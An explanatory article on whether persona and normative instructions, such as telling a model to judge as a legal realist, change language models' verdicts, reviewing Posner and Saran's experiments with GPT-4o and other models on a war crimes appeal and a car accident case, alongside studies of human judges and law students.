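# Do persona and normative instructions, such as "act as a realist judge", change what language models decide?

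## What does it mean to instruct a model how to judge?

Large language models are programs that generate text in response to text, and people have begun to use them for legal and ethical decisions. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner. He cited surveys suggesting that most US federal judges use AI tools in some capacity, and pointed to an AI-driven arbitration platform from the American Arbitration Association. Users often instruct the model how to decide, for example by assigning it a role ("you are a realist judge") or giving it a principle ("treat human dignity as absolute"). They generally hope that the instruction will affect the decision as well as the explanation.

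Telling a model how to judge does not always change its decision. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the papers of an appeal in a war crimes case and asked it to affirm or reverse the conviction. In one version of the case, the model affirmed every time. They then told it to use a legal realist approach, which roughly means looking past formal rules to morality, policy and consequences. The model wrote an opinion about "the realities of modern conflict" and the need to hold accountable those who make war crimes possible, but it still affirmed the conviction.

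The verdict is the decision itself (affirm or reverse, intervene or not), and the rationale is the model's written reasons for it. In this case the rationale changed but the verdict did not. "Judge" here means a decider of legal disputes, though AI researchers also use the word for a model that grades other models' answers.

### How an instruction reaches the model

A chat model receives a conversation as a list of messages. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, each message has a role that marks its source: "system" for OpenAI, "developer" for whoever built the application, and "user" for the person typing. Software converts the messages into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model generates its answer one token at a time. The model therefore receives an instruction about how to judge as text, along with the briefs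 and the statute, rather than through a separate setting for judicial philosophy.

Instructions differ from the rest of the text in the authority that OpenAI trains its models to give them. System messages override developer messages, which override user messages. Quoted text has no authority, so if a quoted prosecution brief demands that the court affirm, the model should weigh the argument but need not obey the demand. OpenAI also notes that users may not see the system and developer messages, so a clerk or litigant who uses a court's software might not know what its makers have told the model about judging.

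A system prompt is text that comes before the user's input and sets the model's role and standing instructions. Posner and Saran's system prompt began "You are an appeals judge in a pending case" and then named the tribunal and the task. OpenAI's current scheme would class such text from an outside researcher as a developer message, but "system prompt" covers both here. A persona prompt tells the model who to be, such as a judge, a juror, or a conservative voter. A normative instruction tells it which principle or consideration should govern the decision.

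"System prompt" thus names a place in the input, while "persona prompt" and "normative instruction" describe content, which can appear in the system prompt or later. Posner and Saran put their realist directive in the instructions that accompanied the case and repeated it in the last line. A model told to be a conservative voter has to infer from its training text what such a voter cares about, whereas an instruction to give weight to human dignity specifies the consideration but not how much it counts. "You are a realist judge" both assigns a persona and gives a normative instruction, so if verdicts change, it is hard to know whether "realist" or "judge" caused the change.

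Model developers recommend assigning roles, but their reasons only partly concern decisions. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends setting a role in the system prompt to focus the model's "behavior and tone", and Anthropic claimed in an earlier guide that roles improve accuracy in work such as legal analysis. A role could improve both the analysis and the tone without changing the verdict.

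### One model, many runs

A model may give different answers to the same question asked twice. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one of them, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier tokens. A token with score z receives a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature.

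Suppose a model is about to write either "affirm" or "reverse", and the score for "affirm" is one point higher. With those scores, it will write "affirm" 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 81 percent at 0.7, and 97 percent at 0.3. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so the model will write "affirm" every time. A model can therefore give the same answer in every run at a low temperature even if its scores only modestly favor that answer.

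Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical outputs either. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation mainly to how servers group requests into batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum. If two tokens are nearly tied, that difference may change which one the model picks, and all the text that follows can then differ. Some newer models don't let users set the temperature. OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, lists Claude Opus 4.7 as ignoring the setting.

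Posner and Saran ran each of four versions of the case with 25 seeds at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 100 decisions. A seed is a number meant to fix the sequence of random draws. When they later repeated the experiment with the same seeds, 24 of the 100 outcomes changed, although the overall pattern held.

Twenty-five runs of one model differ only in their random draws, so they are not equivalent to 25 human judges, who differ in career and temperament. Posner and Saran accept this, and treat their significance tests as describing the stability of a single model rather than a population of deciders. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, describes an extreme case of mistaking runs for people, in which a researcher analyses 1,000 outputs from one model as 1,000 participants and gets confidence intervals that are far too narrow.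 More runs do make it possible to estimate more precisely how often this model affirms on this prompt, but they provide no information about other models, other cases or the same case in different words. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore advises researchers to base sample size on independent units, such as distinct prompt conditions, rather than on the number of outputs.

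### Formalism and realism

Suppose a city bus hits a woman and leaves her unconscious in hospital for eighty days. A statute gives people ninety days to file a claim against the city, and she files on day 93. The court hearing her case has previously held that the deadline has no exceptions, even for illness.

A judge who follows legal formalism decides by legal rules and precedent alone, and dismisses the claim. Legal realism is the view that judges are, and on some versions should be, influenced by morality, policy and other factors outside formal law. A realist judge might ask what the deadline is for. If it exists so that the city can investigate while the evidence is fresh, and city inspectors examined the bus the same afternoon, enforcing it protects nobody and leaves an injured woman without compensation. This judge would probably let the claim go ahead. Another realist might dismiss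 the claim because firm deadlines protect public budgets and spare courts disputes about who was ill enough.

Realism does not dictate a verdict, so a single unchanged verdict cannot show that a model ignored the instruction to be a realist. The instruction is also ambiguous, because realism began in the early twentieth century largely as a description of what judges do, including their quirks, rather than as a method for them to follow. "Use a realist approach" could mean imitating real judges, departing from the law when justice requires it, or just discussing policy as part of the reasoning.

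Experimenters avoid part of this problem by changing one element of a case and checking whether the verdict changes. The precedent effect is the change in outcome when the earlier decision is altered, for example so that it allowed late claims from hospital patients. The sympathy effect is the change in outcome when the law stays the same but the claimant is a well-loved nurse instead of a convicted fraudster. Realists should show a weaker precedent effect than formalists and may show a stronger sympathy effect. Sympathy is only a rough stand-in for realism, though, since a judge can care whether a deadline serves its purpose without caring whether the claimant is likeable.

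"Formalist" can describe either the verdict or the rationale, and the two need not match. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), which concerns courts in Central and Eastern Europe, looks for formalism in the written arguments: heavy reliance on statutory text, a preference for the most local rule over broader principles, and the exclusion of justice, efficiency and politics. Posner and Saran look mainly at outcomes. In the earlier experiment they replicated, the verdicts of 31 US federal judges varied with sympathy for the defendant, yet no judge mentioned it in the rationale. The judges gave formalist reasons for partly realist decisions, whereas GPT-4o, when instructed to be a realist, gave realist reasons for formalist decisions.

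Ignorance of the philosophies is unlikely to be a general explanation, at least for current models. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models label the jurisprudential leanings in 220 US Supreme Court opinions, and the best models agreed with law-trained annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. They also gave ten models a profile of an unnamed justice's leanings and asked how that justice would answer the key question in a case. Accuracy averaged 62 percent, against a no-profile baseline that the design fixed at 50 percent. The best model reached 71 percent, and the weakest barely improved on that baseline. The models therefore showed some skill, though limited, at predicting someone else's vote, but a model could predict a realist's vote correctly and still reason as a formalist when deciding the case itself.

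### Four questions about any effect

A claim that an instruction "works" can conflate four questions: whether the verdict changes, whether the rationale changes, whether the change goes in the intended direction, and whether it is larger than the change from rewording the prompt or running it again.

Suppose that in the bus case a model dismisses the claim in 20 of 25 runs with no special instruction, and in 17 of 25 with a realist instruction. The claimant's three extra wins could easily be chance. If the model's underlying rate of dismissal is 80 percent, more than nine in ten batches of 25 runs with the same prompt will contain between 17 and 23 dismissals. An experimenter could also miss a real effect. If the instruction raised the claimant's chance of winning from zero to 3 percent, all 25 runs would still end in dismissal nearly half the time.

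Rerunning a prompt is not enough to show that an instruction's meaning changed a model's decision, because a model can give the same answer every time to one wording and a different answer to another. Lin describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences in moral dilemmas. Any added sentence changes the prompt's wording as well as its meaning, so researchers need to know how sentences irrelevant to the decision would have affected the answer before they attribute a change to the meaning. Posner and Saran concede that they cannot be certain on this point about their own attempts to steer GPT-4o.

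Steerability means how far verdicts move in the intended direction, so a change in verdicts is not enough to show it. If the realist instruction led the model to dismiss more often in the bus case, but not for any reason related to policy or fairness, the verdicts would have changed without the instruction having its intended effect.

Instructions change a model's stated rationale more easily than anything else, but such changes are the weakest evidence about its decision. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to explain why its decision fitted the assigned philosophy, so the realist language in its opinion was partly a response to that request. In the lecture, Posner said of AI systems' stated reasons that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses the same gap in ethics, where a model may produce acceptable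 answers and imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Haas and colleagues, whose work the paper draws on, call this the facsimile problem.

### Wanted and unwanted sensitivity

Researchers use "sensitive" as praise in some papers and as a complaint in others. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), moral sensitivity is the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation from a mass of other information, and a model should have more of it. Prompt sensitivity is change in a model's output caused by wording that does not alter the meaning of the question, and a model should have less. A good decider needs to respond to some inputs and ignore others, so a bare finding that a model is "sensitive to prompts" is neither good nor bad news until one knows what changed. In the bus case the sorting might go like this:

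| What changes | Should a formalist's verdict respond? | Should a realist's? |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier decision allowed late claims from hospital patients | Yes | Yes, but less |
| A binding court rule now excuses delays that harmed nobody | Yes | Yes |
| The claimant is a well-loved nurse, not a convicted fraudster | No | Disputed |
| The prompt lists "allow" before "dismiss" | No | No |

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tests this sorting. It adds irrelevant details and old chat history to moral cases, checks that the additions leave the moral content unchanged, and measures whether models still identify the same relevant features. It reports more optimistic results than most earlier work. However, it measures only which features a model lists, and a model could list the right ones and still give a different verdict.

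The method depends on agreement about what is irrelevant, which does not always exist in law. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) asks whether judges who depart from formal law in pursuit of justice are making an error. Some legal rules are deliberately loose standards, so a judge who seems to depart from the law may be using the discretion it allows. The paper adds that, on a realist view, such departures may help the law develop and keep public acceptance, in which case a model that never departs from formal law is a danger to the rule of law.

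Persona prompts are even harder to place in the table. If a court tells its software to excuse harmless delays, the parties can read that reason and contest it. But if the court tells the software to be a conservative judge and the injured woman loses, the verdict has depended on who was supposedly deciding. Human courts have that problem too, since judges can reach different judgments from the same statutes and precedents, but few courts would choose to write a judge's leanings into the instructions.

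## How do models decide court cases when they are only told to be a judge?

To measure the effect of an instruction such as "use a realist approach", researchers need to know how the model decides without it. Posner and Saran measured this baseline in two cases that human judges had already decided in experiments, an appeal about war crimes and a dispute about a car accident. They gave the models nearly the same case materials as the judges and told the models which court they sat on, but not how to judge. Since "You are an appeals judge" is itself a persona prompt, the baseline doesn't show how a model would decide with no role at all.

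### The war crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked 31 US federal judges to decide a lightly altered version of a real appeal. The original defendant, Momčilo Perišić, was the Yugoslav army's most senior officer and had supplied a Bosnian Serb force that attacked civilians. Each judge had 50 minutes with a tablet containing a statement of agreed facts, a brief from each side, the tribunal's statute, the trial judgment and one earlier appeal decision. The judges then affirmed or reversed the conviction and wrote a short explanation.

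The tribunal's statute makes aiding and abetting a crime but does not define it. The general in the experiment had sent ammunition, fuel and officers to a force that he knew was killing civilians. The prosecution conceded that he had not aimed this help at the killings in particular. The appeal therefore depended on whether aiding and abetting requires help "specifically directed" at a crime, since the conviction would be overturned if it does.

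Spamann and Klöhn varied the defendant and the precedent. The study's *Online Appendix* (2026) describes one defendant, Ante Horvat, as a Croat who expresses deep regret for the bloodshed and later helps run a reconciliation commission. The other, Borislav Vuković, is a Serb who told the trial court that his only regret about the war was how few of Serbia's enemies it had killed. Neither man's attitude bears on the legal question. Half the judges received the Šainović decision, which supports affirming the conviction because it rejects the requirement that aid be specifically directed at a crime. The other half received Vasiljević, which supports reversing it because it describes aiding and abetting as acts "specifically directed" at a crime.

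A formalist should follow the precedent whoever the defendant is, while a realist may be more lenient toward Horvat. The two philosophies therefore conflict when Horvat's case has the unfavorable precedent, Šainović, and when Vuković's has the favorable one, Vasiljević. A realist should reverse more often for Horvat than for Vuković, but might still affirm both convictions.

The table compares the predictions with the share of each group that affirmed, calculated from the differences Posner and Saran report. It includes 91 students at elite US law schools who were given the same case in Spamann and Klöhn (2024), *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*

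| Defendant and precedent | Formalist | Realist | Judges affirmed | Students affirmed | GPT-4o affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat, Šainović | Affirm | Reverse | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Horvat, Vasiljević | Reverse | Reverse | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Vuković, Šainović | Affirm | Affirm | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Vuković, Vasiljević | Reverse | Affirm | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The judges affirmed 93 percent of Vuković's convictions and 56 percent of Horvat's, a sympathy effect of 37 points. Spamann and Klöhn originally reported 45 points, but the lower figure corrects the votes of three judges who had entered a reversal and then written reasons for affirming. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant.

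The judges' written reasons suggest how sympathy could affect a verdict without appearing in the rationale. According to the coding in the *Online Appendix*, all five judges who discussed Šainović in Vuković's case followed it, but only three of the six who discussed it in Horvat's case did. One of the other three argued that Horvat, unlike the defendant in Šainović, had not commanded the unit that committed the crimes or been present at the scene. The same argument could have been made for Vuković. The numbers are tiny, but they are consistent with judges looking harder for legal grounds to rule for a defendant they like.

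### GPT-4o and other models on the same appeal

The trial judgment was about 229,000 tokens long, but GPT-4o could process only 128,000 at once. Posner and Saran therefore had the model summarise the judgment and the precedent, then gave it those summaries with the full statute, agreed facts and briefs. The model decided the appeal 25 times in each of the four conditions.

When the defendant was Horvat and the precedent was Šainović, GPT-4o affirmed in all 25 runs, 60 points above the judges' rate. Across both defendants, it affirmed 98 percent of the time with Šainović and 76 percent with Vasiljević, a precedent effect of 22 points. It affirmed slightly more often for Horvat than for Vuković, the reverse of the judges' pattern, but this difference could be due to chance. The students also followed the precedent and ignored the defendant, and their precedent effect was somewhat larger, at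 32 points.

GPT-4o did not always follow precedent. When given Vasiljević, which supported reversal, it still affirmed in 38 of 50 runs. Posner and Saran suspect a bias towards affirming, since appeals courts affirm most of the decisions they review and a model trained on legal text may have picked up that pattern. If so, some of the perfect record against Horvat reflects this bias rather than deference to Šainović.

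GPT-4o's rationales were more uniformly legalistic than its verdicts. It mentioned precedent in 99 percent of them and policy in none. Judges mentioned precedent in 61 percent of theirs and policy in 16 percent, while students mentioned both precedent and policy at the same rate, 63 percent. Unlike three of the judges, GPT-4o never wrote reasons that contradicted its verdict. Having to give reasons might have pushed the model towards legal rules, so Posner and Saran also asked for the verdict alone, and got broadly the same results.

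They then reran the experiment 14 times, using seven models at two temperatures each. In 12 of the reruns the model's verdicts were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Both exceptions came from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that does not work through a problem step by step before answering.

A model can be closer to the students than to the judges and still differ from the students by a lot. Google's Gemini 3 Pro differed from the students by 33 points on average across the four conditions, and from the judges by 58 or 60, depending on the temperature. Always following the supplied precedent would produce a difference of about 35 points from the students and 58 from the judges. So Gemini 3 Pro probably followed the precedent almost every time, which neither the students nor GPT-4o did.

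Sympathy effects were much less stable. Of the eight reruns with models that could read every document in full, four showed a sympathy effect. Meta's Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant at both temperatures. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on him at one temperature and showed no sympathy effect at the other. GPT-4.1 showed no sympathy effect at 0.7 and affirmed more often when the precedent supported reversal. At 1.0 it followed the precedent and also favoured Horvat. A court that tested GPT-4.1 at only one of these temperatures would be misled about how it decides cases.

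### A car accident and two states' laws

Posner and Saran's second study, *Silicon Formalism*, uses a more ordinary dispute than Horvat's case. The dispute comes from *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, in which Klerman and Spamann (2022) asked 61 US federal judges which state's law should set the damages after a car accident. A passenger, the driver's friend, was badly hurt, and a court valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska had no cap. The friends lived in one of these states and crashed in the other.

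Which state's law applied depended on where the court sat. Wyoming has a rule that courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard that courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both parties lived at the time of the accident. They varied the court, the place of the accident and which of the two friends seemed more sympathetic to make eight versions of the case.

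The judges reached the answer that the experimenters counted as correct in 32 of 61 cases (52 percent). GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, reached it in all 200 runs, 25 for each version. This time the model read every document in full. Its system prompt described the task and gave it the role of a federal district judge, again with no judicial philosophy.

Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party, so sympathy, which fits the war crimes case, does not explain why some judges departed from the expected answer here. *Silicon Formalism* offers two other explanations. One is that judges dislike damage caps. The law called for the cap in 46 percent of the judges' cases, and they applied it in 31 percent, but the study was too small to establish that preference firmly. The other is simple error, which reflects neither formalism nor realism. Of the 26 judges who departed from the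 expected answer under the South Dakota standard, 14 looked at where the parties lived after the accident, when the driver had moved away, instead of where they lived when it happened.

The other models varied widely in how often they followed the expected law, but none showed a sympathy effect. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the expected law in 92 percent of runs, GPT-4o in 90 percent, o4-mini in 79 percent, Llama 4 Maverick in 75 percent, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 in 50 percent.

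GPT-4.1 complied 50 percent of the time because it always chose the law of the state where the parties lived, so it followed the South Dakota standard every time and the Wyoming rule never. It is impossible to tell from the overall rate alone whether a model gives a fixed answer like this, guesses at random, or weighs each case and often disagrees with the rule.

GPT-4o's errors also followed a pattern. All 21 came in South Dakota cases where the expected answer was Kansas law, and each time the model chose Nebraska law, which avoided the cap. In 12 of them it made the same mistake about dates as the judges, and in seven its reasons mentioned that Nebraska had no cap. Seventeen judges also chose Nebraska law where Kansas law was expected, but none of them mentioned the cap.

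### How much formalism do these results show?

Posner and Saran conclude that the models are formalists. The accident case supports this better than the war crimes case, where it is hard to say what a formalist should have done. The earlier decisions came from the same appeals chamber and were persuasive rather than binding in the experiment, so a judge could lawfully decline to follow them. In his invitation to the law professors, Spamann described the precedents as "dicta or distinguishable". Dicta are remarks in an opinion that were not needed to decide the case, and later courts may give them little weight.

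The two precedents also differed in how directly they addressed specific direction. Šainović rejected it after a long review of the case law, while Vasiljević mentioned it in passing when explaining a different form of liability. Nine judges discussed Vasiljević in their reasons and seven declined to follow it, several of them because they read the passage as dicta. A careful formalist could therefore affirm the conviction in all four conditions. On that reading, no special bias is needed to explain GPT-4o's 76 percent affirmance rate with Vasiljević, and a model that reverses whenever it sees Vasiljević may be treating a passing remark as settled law. Posner and Saran note that "precedent-following" might be a better term than formalism for what they measured.

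The real tribunal was divided on the same point. IRMCT's *Specific direction*, an entry in the case-law database of the tribunal's successor, records that the appeals chamber in Šainović had to choose between its own conflicting decisions. The chamber rejected the specific-direction requirement again in 2015, by three votes to two. Opinio Juris' *The Arbitrariness of ICTY Jurisprudence (Specific-Direction Style)* (2015) called that outcome completely predictable from which judges were in the majority.

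The human results are also unreliable. The judges' 40 percent affirmance rate, which produces the 60-point gap, comes from about ten people, and the 83 percent below it in the table comes from six. Taken literally, these figures mean that judges were about twice as likely to affirm Horvat's conviction when the precedent favoured him, which no theory of judging predicts.

*Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger study, in which 299 judges from seven countries, including those from the US experiment, decided the same appeal. The judges affirmed Vuković's conviction nine percentage points more often than Horvat's, a far smaller gap than among the Americans alone. The precedent moved verdicts by five or six points. None of these differences was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Outside the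 United States, some judges received a disguised version of the ruling that had acquitted Perišić on identical facts, and even that lowered affirmance by only six points. The finding that judges give precedent little weight has therefore held up better than the idea that they decide this case mainly by sympathy, which is much weaker than the first experiment suggested. GPT-4o still responded to precedent more than the judges did.

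Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries given to GPT-4o may have left out the subtle signs of sympathy, which would explain why it did not respond to them when some models that read the full documents did. However, those signs were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word. When the researchers later told it to consider sympathy, it wrote about Horvat's reconciliation work, so it had that information. The models that read the full documents also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, any of which could explain the sympathy effects.

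In the accident case, the main doubt is whether the answer key is correct. Under South Dakota's standard, courts consider where the injury happened, where the careless driving took place, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. Official commentary says that the law of a shared home state is "likely" to apply to damages, but not that it must. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all in Kansas, and *Silicon Formalism* doubts that this was an error. Klerman and Spamann reply that South Dakota's courts have in practice made using the shared home state's law close to a rule. Both South Dakota decisions in the file applied the law of the parties' home state.

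If the standard does allow either answer, only the Wyoming cases test whether judges and models follow the law. There, 10 of 13 judges (77 percent) followed the rule, as did GPT-5 in all 100 runs. The gap between GPT-5 and the judges shrinks from 48 percentage points to 23, and that figure is based on only 13 judges. GPT-5 also gave the same answer in all 100 South Dakota runs, but since the law would have left room for judgment there, its consistency wouldn't show that everyone who disagreed was wrong.

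### Is a formalist model a better judge?

Posner and Saran's main argument against GPT-4o as a judge, which they consider decisive, is that it resembles students. They reason that if following precedent and ignoring sympathy made GPT-4o a better judge than the professionals, the students would be better judges than the professionals too, and hardly anyone believes that.

This argument is weaker than the paper suggests. Students could answer one narrow legal question better than judges and still be worse at a judge's job, which includes running trials, assessing witnesses and finding facts. The experiment supplied all the facts. The argument also assumes that the judges' departures reflect what they have learned from experience, which may be true of some. But a defendant's hateful remark is a poor reason to read the law of aiding and abetting more broadly, and many departures in the accident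 case were mistakes about dates.

The models' resemblance to the students is also limited. Students discussed policy in most of their rationales, but GPT-4o never did, and Gemini 3 Pro's verdicts differed greatly from the students'. Holste and Spamann (2025) find in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* that lay people usually behave very differently from judges on specifically legal tasks. Students are therefore a poor guide to how judges will decide, but this does not show which group decides better.

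The case for formalism is that judges who pursue their own idea of a good outcome can defeat the purpose of a law. Posner and Saran discuss a study by Kleinberg and colleagues of bail in New York, where judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court. A statistical model with the same information predicted this better than the judges, and using it could have cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. The judges did worse partly because many also weighed the seriousness of the charge and public safety, which the law excluded. But few laws have a single measurable goal. Most leave gaps, and judges who fill them sensibly can prevent absurd results.

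The damage cap tests the realist view better than Vuković's character does, because a judge might reasonably think it unjust for a woman with permanent scars to receive a third of what a court says she has lost. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap in 2019, a year or two after the judges in the experiment avoided it. GPT-5, which worked from the older law in the file, applied the cap in all 100 runs that called for it.

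A formalist can answer that the Kansas court removed the cap openly, in a ruling that lawyers and legislators could read and criticise. Two judges under the Wyoming rule also openly refused to apply the cap, citing a public policy exception. The 17 judges who avoided the cap under the South Dakota standard wrote instead about domicile and points of contact, so the injured woman's opponent could not have learned from their opinions whether the cap had influenced their decisions.

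## Did telling the model to be a realist change its verdicts?

Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide Horvat's appeal as a realist, and it affirmed his conviction, as it had in all 25 runs without the instruction. It also affirmed when they told it to follow each of four other judicial philosophies. They tried these instructions only on the version of the case where the precedent was Šainović, which supports the conviction. The model and the US federal judges differed most on that version, because the judges had affirmed only 40 percent of the time.

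The philosophy prompts were part of a longer series of attempts to make GPT-4o decide like the judges. The researchers rewrote the system prompt to suit each attempt. For most attempts, they also measured the average gap between the model's and the judges' affirmance rates across the four versions of the case.

| Instruction to GPT-4o | Precedent effect? | Sympathy effect? | Average gap from judges |
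|---|---|---|---|
| Decide as an appeals judge (original prompt) | Yes | No | 21 points |
| Predict how 25 judges would vote | No | No | 23 points |
| Consider how sympathetic the defendant is | No | No | 18 points |
| Use a named judicial philosophy | Not tested | Not tested | Not reported |
| Assess the ruling as a legal scholar | Yes, stronger | Yes, direction unclear | 22 points |
| Decide as a subject in an experiment | Yes | No | Not reported |

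### Asking for predictions, then for sympathy

Posner and Saran wondered whether they should ask GPT-4o to predict a decision instead of making one, since language models work by predicting text. They told it to imagine "25 ICTY Appeals Court judges" (the ICTY is the tribunal that heard the original case) and predict how many would affirm. It predicted 18 in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth. Each time, it wrote that the prosecution's argument was convincing but that a minority of judges might reverse.

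The researchers thought these predictions seemed meaningless because they hardly changed with the defendant or the precedent. But the overall rate was about right: GPT-4o predicted 71 affirmances out of 100, and the 31 federal judges affirmed 74 percent of the time. Some of the variation it missed may also be noise. In the larger seven-country study, neither the defendant nor the precedent changed the affirmance rate much, so predicting nearly the same rate in every condition would have been reasonable. The prompt was also about the tribunal's own judges, while the benchmark came from American judges.

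Next they went back to asking for a decision, but told GPT-4o to "take into consideration how sympathetic or unsympathetic the defendant is", since real judges often do, and repeated this at the end of the prompt. The average gap fell to 18 points, the best score of any prompt, because the precedent effect disappeared. The model's verdicts still did not differ significantly between Horvat and the other defendant.

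This improved the score because the judges had affirmed more than 80 percent of the time when the precedent was Vasiljević, which supports reversal. A model that stops following Vasiljević and affirms more often will match the judges more closely, whatever the cause. The instruction therefore changed verdicts, but not in the intended direction. GPT-4o still cited precedent in 89 percent of its rationales, even though its verdicts no longer detectably depended on which precedent it received.

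In many of its rationales, GPT-4o mentioned Horvat's later work for reconciliation and then dismissed it. In one, it conceded that his efforts were notable but said they "do not mitigate the severity of his actions during the war". Posner and Saran call this a refusal to consider sympathy. But a judge can consider a defendant's regret and conclude that it has no bearing on the meaning of aiding and abetting, and the prompt didn't say how much weight sympathy should have. Two rewordings, one of which asked specifically about regret, made no significant difference, but neither told the model that regret should count in a defendant's favour. These prompts tested whether GPT-4o would treat sympathy as a reason to reverse once someone had mentioned it, but not whether it would follow an explicit instruction to be lenient.

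### Fuller's five judges

In 1949 the legal philosopher Lon Fuller published "The Case of the Speluncean Explorers", a story in which trapped, starving cave explorers throw dice to choose one of their group, then kill and eat him. The survivors are rescued and tried for murder, and five fictional judges write conflicting opinions about whether they are guilty. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the full text and asked how each judge would vote in Horvat's case with the Šainović precedent.

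This time the verdicts differed. GPT-4o predicted that Chief Justice Truepenny and Justice Keen, whom it called legal positivists, would affirm because the law as written supported the conviction. It assigned Justice Foster to natural law, the view that law must conform to morality, and predicted that he would reverse because he would see less moral guilt in help that was not aimed at a crime. It predicted that Justice Handy, a pragmatist, would also reverse, because convicting Horvat might have "a chilling effect on legitimate military support", and that Justice Tatting would be too torn to decide.

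The researchers find these predictions reasonable, though "a bit wobbly" in their labels. But each predicted vote matches that judge's vote in Fuller's story. The two who found the explorers guilty affirm Horvat's conviction, the two who would have acquitted them reverse it, and the one who withdrew from the explorers' case abstains again. GPT-4o could have copied the five votes from the story and written reasons to fit. To rule this out, an experimenter would need a case in which a judge's philosophy calls for a different vote from the one he cast in the story. Keen, for example, applies statutes strictly, so he should acquit a defendant whose conduct was terrible but fell outside the wording of the law.

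The format may also have encouraged disagreement, since the prompt asked about five judges together and supplied an article in which the same five disagree. This task is quite different from asking the model for one decision of its own.

### The philosophy prompts

Posner and Saran then returned to the original prompt and told GPT-4o that judges may reach different conclusions depending on their philosophy. They instructed it to follow one, such as legal formalism. They tried all five philosophies, and GPT-4o affirmed every time.

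The realist opinion begins with a realist principle, that a judge should consider the social and political effects of a decision "rather than merely adhering to abstract legal doctrines", but the next sentence relies on Šainović. The opinion then offers a policy argument that requiring proof that help was specifically directed at a crime "would unduly narrow the scope of liability" and make it hard to prosecute people who enable war crimes from a distance. It uses policy to defend the existing rule, without considering whether policy might justify departing from it. As the researchers put it, GPT-4o seems to treat a realist as someone who defends the law while applying it.

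That is a fair description of this opinion, but a realist could also have written it. The tribunal's earlier decisions conflicted, and a judge choosing between them might care whether commanders who arm killers can escape punishment. Handy's predicted argument about legitimate military support is a policy reason for the opposite verdict. A careful realist would have weighed the two, but GPT-4o mentioned only the one that supported its verdict. Nobody asked it to decide a version in which policy clearly favoured reversal.

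"Realist" may also have been too vague a word to change the verdict. When GPT-4o classified Fuller's judges, it labelled only Tatting, who couldn't make up his mind, a legal realist. Posner and Saran count Foster and Handy as realists too. The results for natural law and pragmatism are therefore better evidence. GPT-4o predicted that judges with those philosophies would reverse, yet it affirmed when told to apply the same philosophies itself. If it wasn't just copying the judges' votes when it made those predictions, it could identify the verdict a philosophy supports without adopting that verdict.

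### How much does an unchanged verdict show?

Even 25 affirmances in a row would not prove that the realist instruction had no effect. Suppose the instruction gives the model some true chance *r* of reversing, and that the runs are independent. The probability of seeing no reversals in *n* runs is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest reversal rate that the data leave plausible, known as a one-sided 95 percent bound:

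*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 25 runs and no reversals, the upper bound on the reversal rate is about 11 percent. The instruction could cause a reversal in one case out of ten, which would matter a great deal to defendants, and 25 runs would still miss it quite often. Lowering the bound to 1 percent would take about 300 runs without a reversal. But 25 affirmances would be more than enough to rule out human-like behaviour. The judges reversed 60 percent of the time in this version, and a model with the same reversal rate would affirm 25 times in a row about once in nine billion attempts.

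However, Posner and Saran do not state how many times they ran each philosophy prompt. They write that GPT-4o "affirmed the conviction each time" and kept its 100 percent rate, which could mean 25 runs per philosophy or only one. With a single run, the bound is 95 percent, so one result would provide almost no evidence about realism. The three philosophies they class as realist would together provide a little more. If each had made the model reverse as often as the judges did, three single runs would all end in affirmance about 6 percent of the time.

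The choice of case version also limits what the test could detect. The experimenters reasonably started with the version where the model was furthest from the judges, but GPT-4o already affirmed in every run there, so a formalist instruction could not have strengthened that pattern. In Vuković's case with the Vasiljević precedent, GPT-4o affirmed 72 percent of the time, so verdicts could have moved either way. By the experimenters' predictions, a formalist instruction should have made the model reverse more often there, and a realist instruction should have made it affirm more often. Because they tried the philosophies with only one defendant and one precedent, nobody can calculate a sympathy effect or a precedent effect for any philosophy.

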